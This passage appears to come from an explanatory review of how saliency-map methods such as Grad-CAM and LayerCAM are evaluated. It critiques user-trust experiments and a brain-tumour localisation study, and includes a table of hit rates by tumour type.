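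Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the network. However, the viewers judged how well a map described the object, which they could do without knowing anything about the network. Suppose one network recognises boats by their hulls and another by the water. A method that always outlined the boat would probably win the vote for both networks, and viewers would have no reason to trust the second one less. A faithful method would highlight the water for the second network and might lose the vote as a result.

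The choice of photographs also made it impossible to test whether viewers trusted the network when they should. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose them from the five classes the network recognised best, each scoring above 0.94 on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. Trust based on a map is justified only if such maps also make people doubt a faulty network. Researchers could test this by showing viewers maps from good networks and from networks with known faults, then checking whether they could tell which ones to rely on.

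In Desai and Ramaswamy's second experiment, viewers had to name the class that a visualisation showed. They were right 73.6 per cent of the time with Guided Ablation-CAM and 65.4 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM. This task has a correct answer, and it can reveal when a map for "dog" also highlights the cat.

Still, the experiment measures how clearly a picture shows one object. A program that cut the dog out of the photograph would do very well without using the classifier. Both visualisations also include the fine detail of guided backpropagation, so the difference of 8.2 points must come from the heatmaps. But the experiment doesn't measure how recognisable the heatmaps are on their own.

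### Tumours in brain scans

In medicine, a doctor may want to know both why a network gave its answer and where the disease is. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared maps with marked tumour outlines in 859 slices from brain scans. They used the same network as in their randomisation test. The table gives the percentage of slices in which the map's brightest point fell on the tumour:

| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour | All |
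|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image | 3.9 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.4 | 46.9 | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.4 | 53.1 | 0.7 | 23.6 |
| LayerCAM | 20.1 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 30.7 |
| HiResCAM | 12.2 | 55.7 | 5.7 | 25.4 |

The maps contain some information about the tumour's position, since a point placed at random would hit it in only about 3 per cent of slices. But even LayerCAM's brightest point missed the tumour in more than two thirds of slices, although the network's diagnosis was nearly always right.

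Part of the problem is that the deepest layer has only an 8 by 8 grid, and a pituitary tumour covers less than one position on it on average. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a 30 by 30 layer to their own method, its success rate on pituitary tumours rose from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent. Finer layers might also help LayerCAM.

Grid size can't explain the difference between gliomas and meningiomas, which cover similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, and the evidence for them probably lies mostly inside the outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use these changes outside the marked tumour, in which case a faithful map would score badly. One could test this by covering the tumour and the swollen tissue in turn and measuring the class score each time.

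LayerCAM's first place isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because its map for this network hardly changed when the classifier was random. LayerCAM also does not lead on another measure, which divides the share of the map's brightness inside the tumour's outline by the tumour's share of the image. An evenly bright map scores 1. The median score was 2.02 for HiResCAM, 1.76 for Grad-CAM++, 1.67 for LayerCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. For pituitary tumours alone, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38, so it put less brightness on the tumour than an evenly bright map would.
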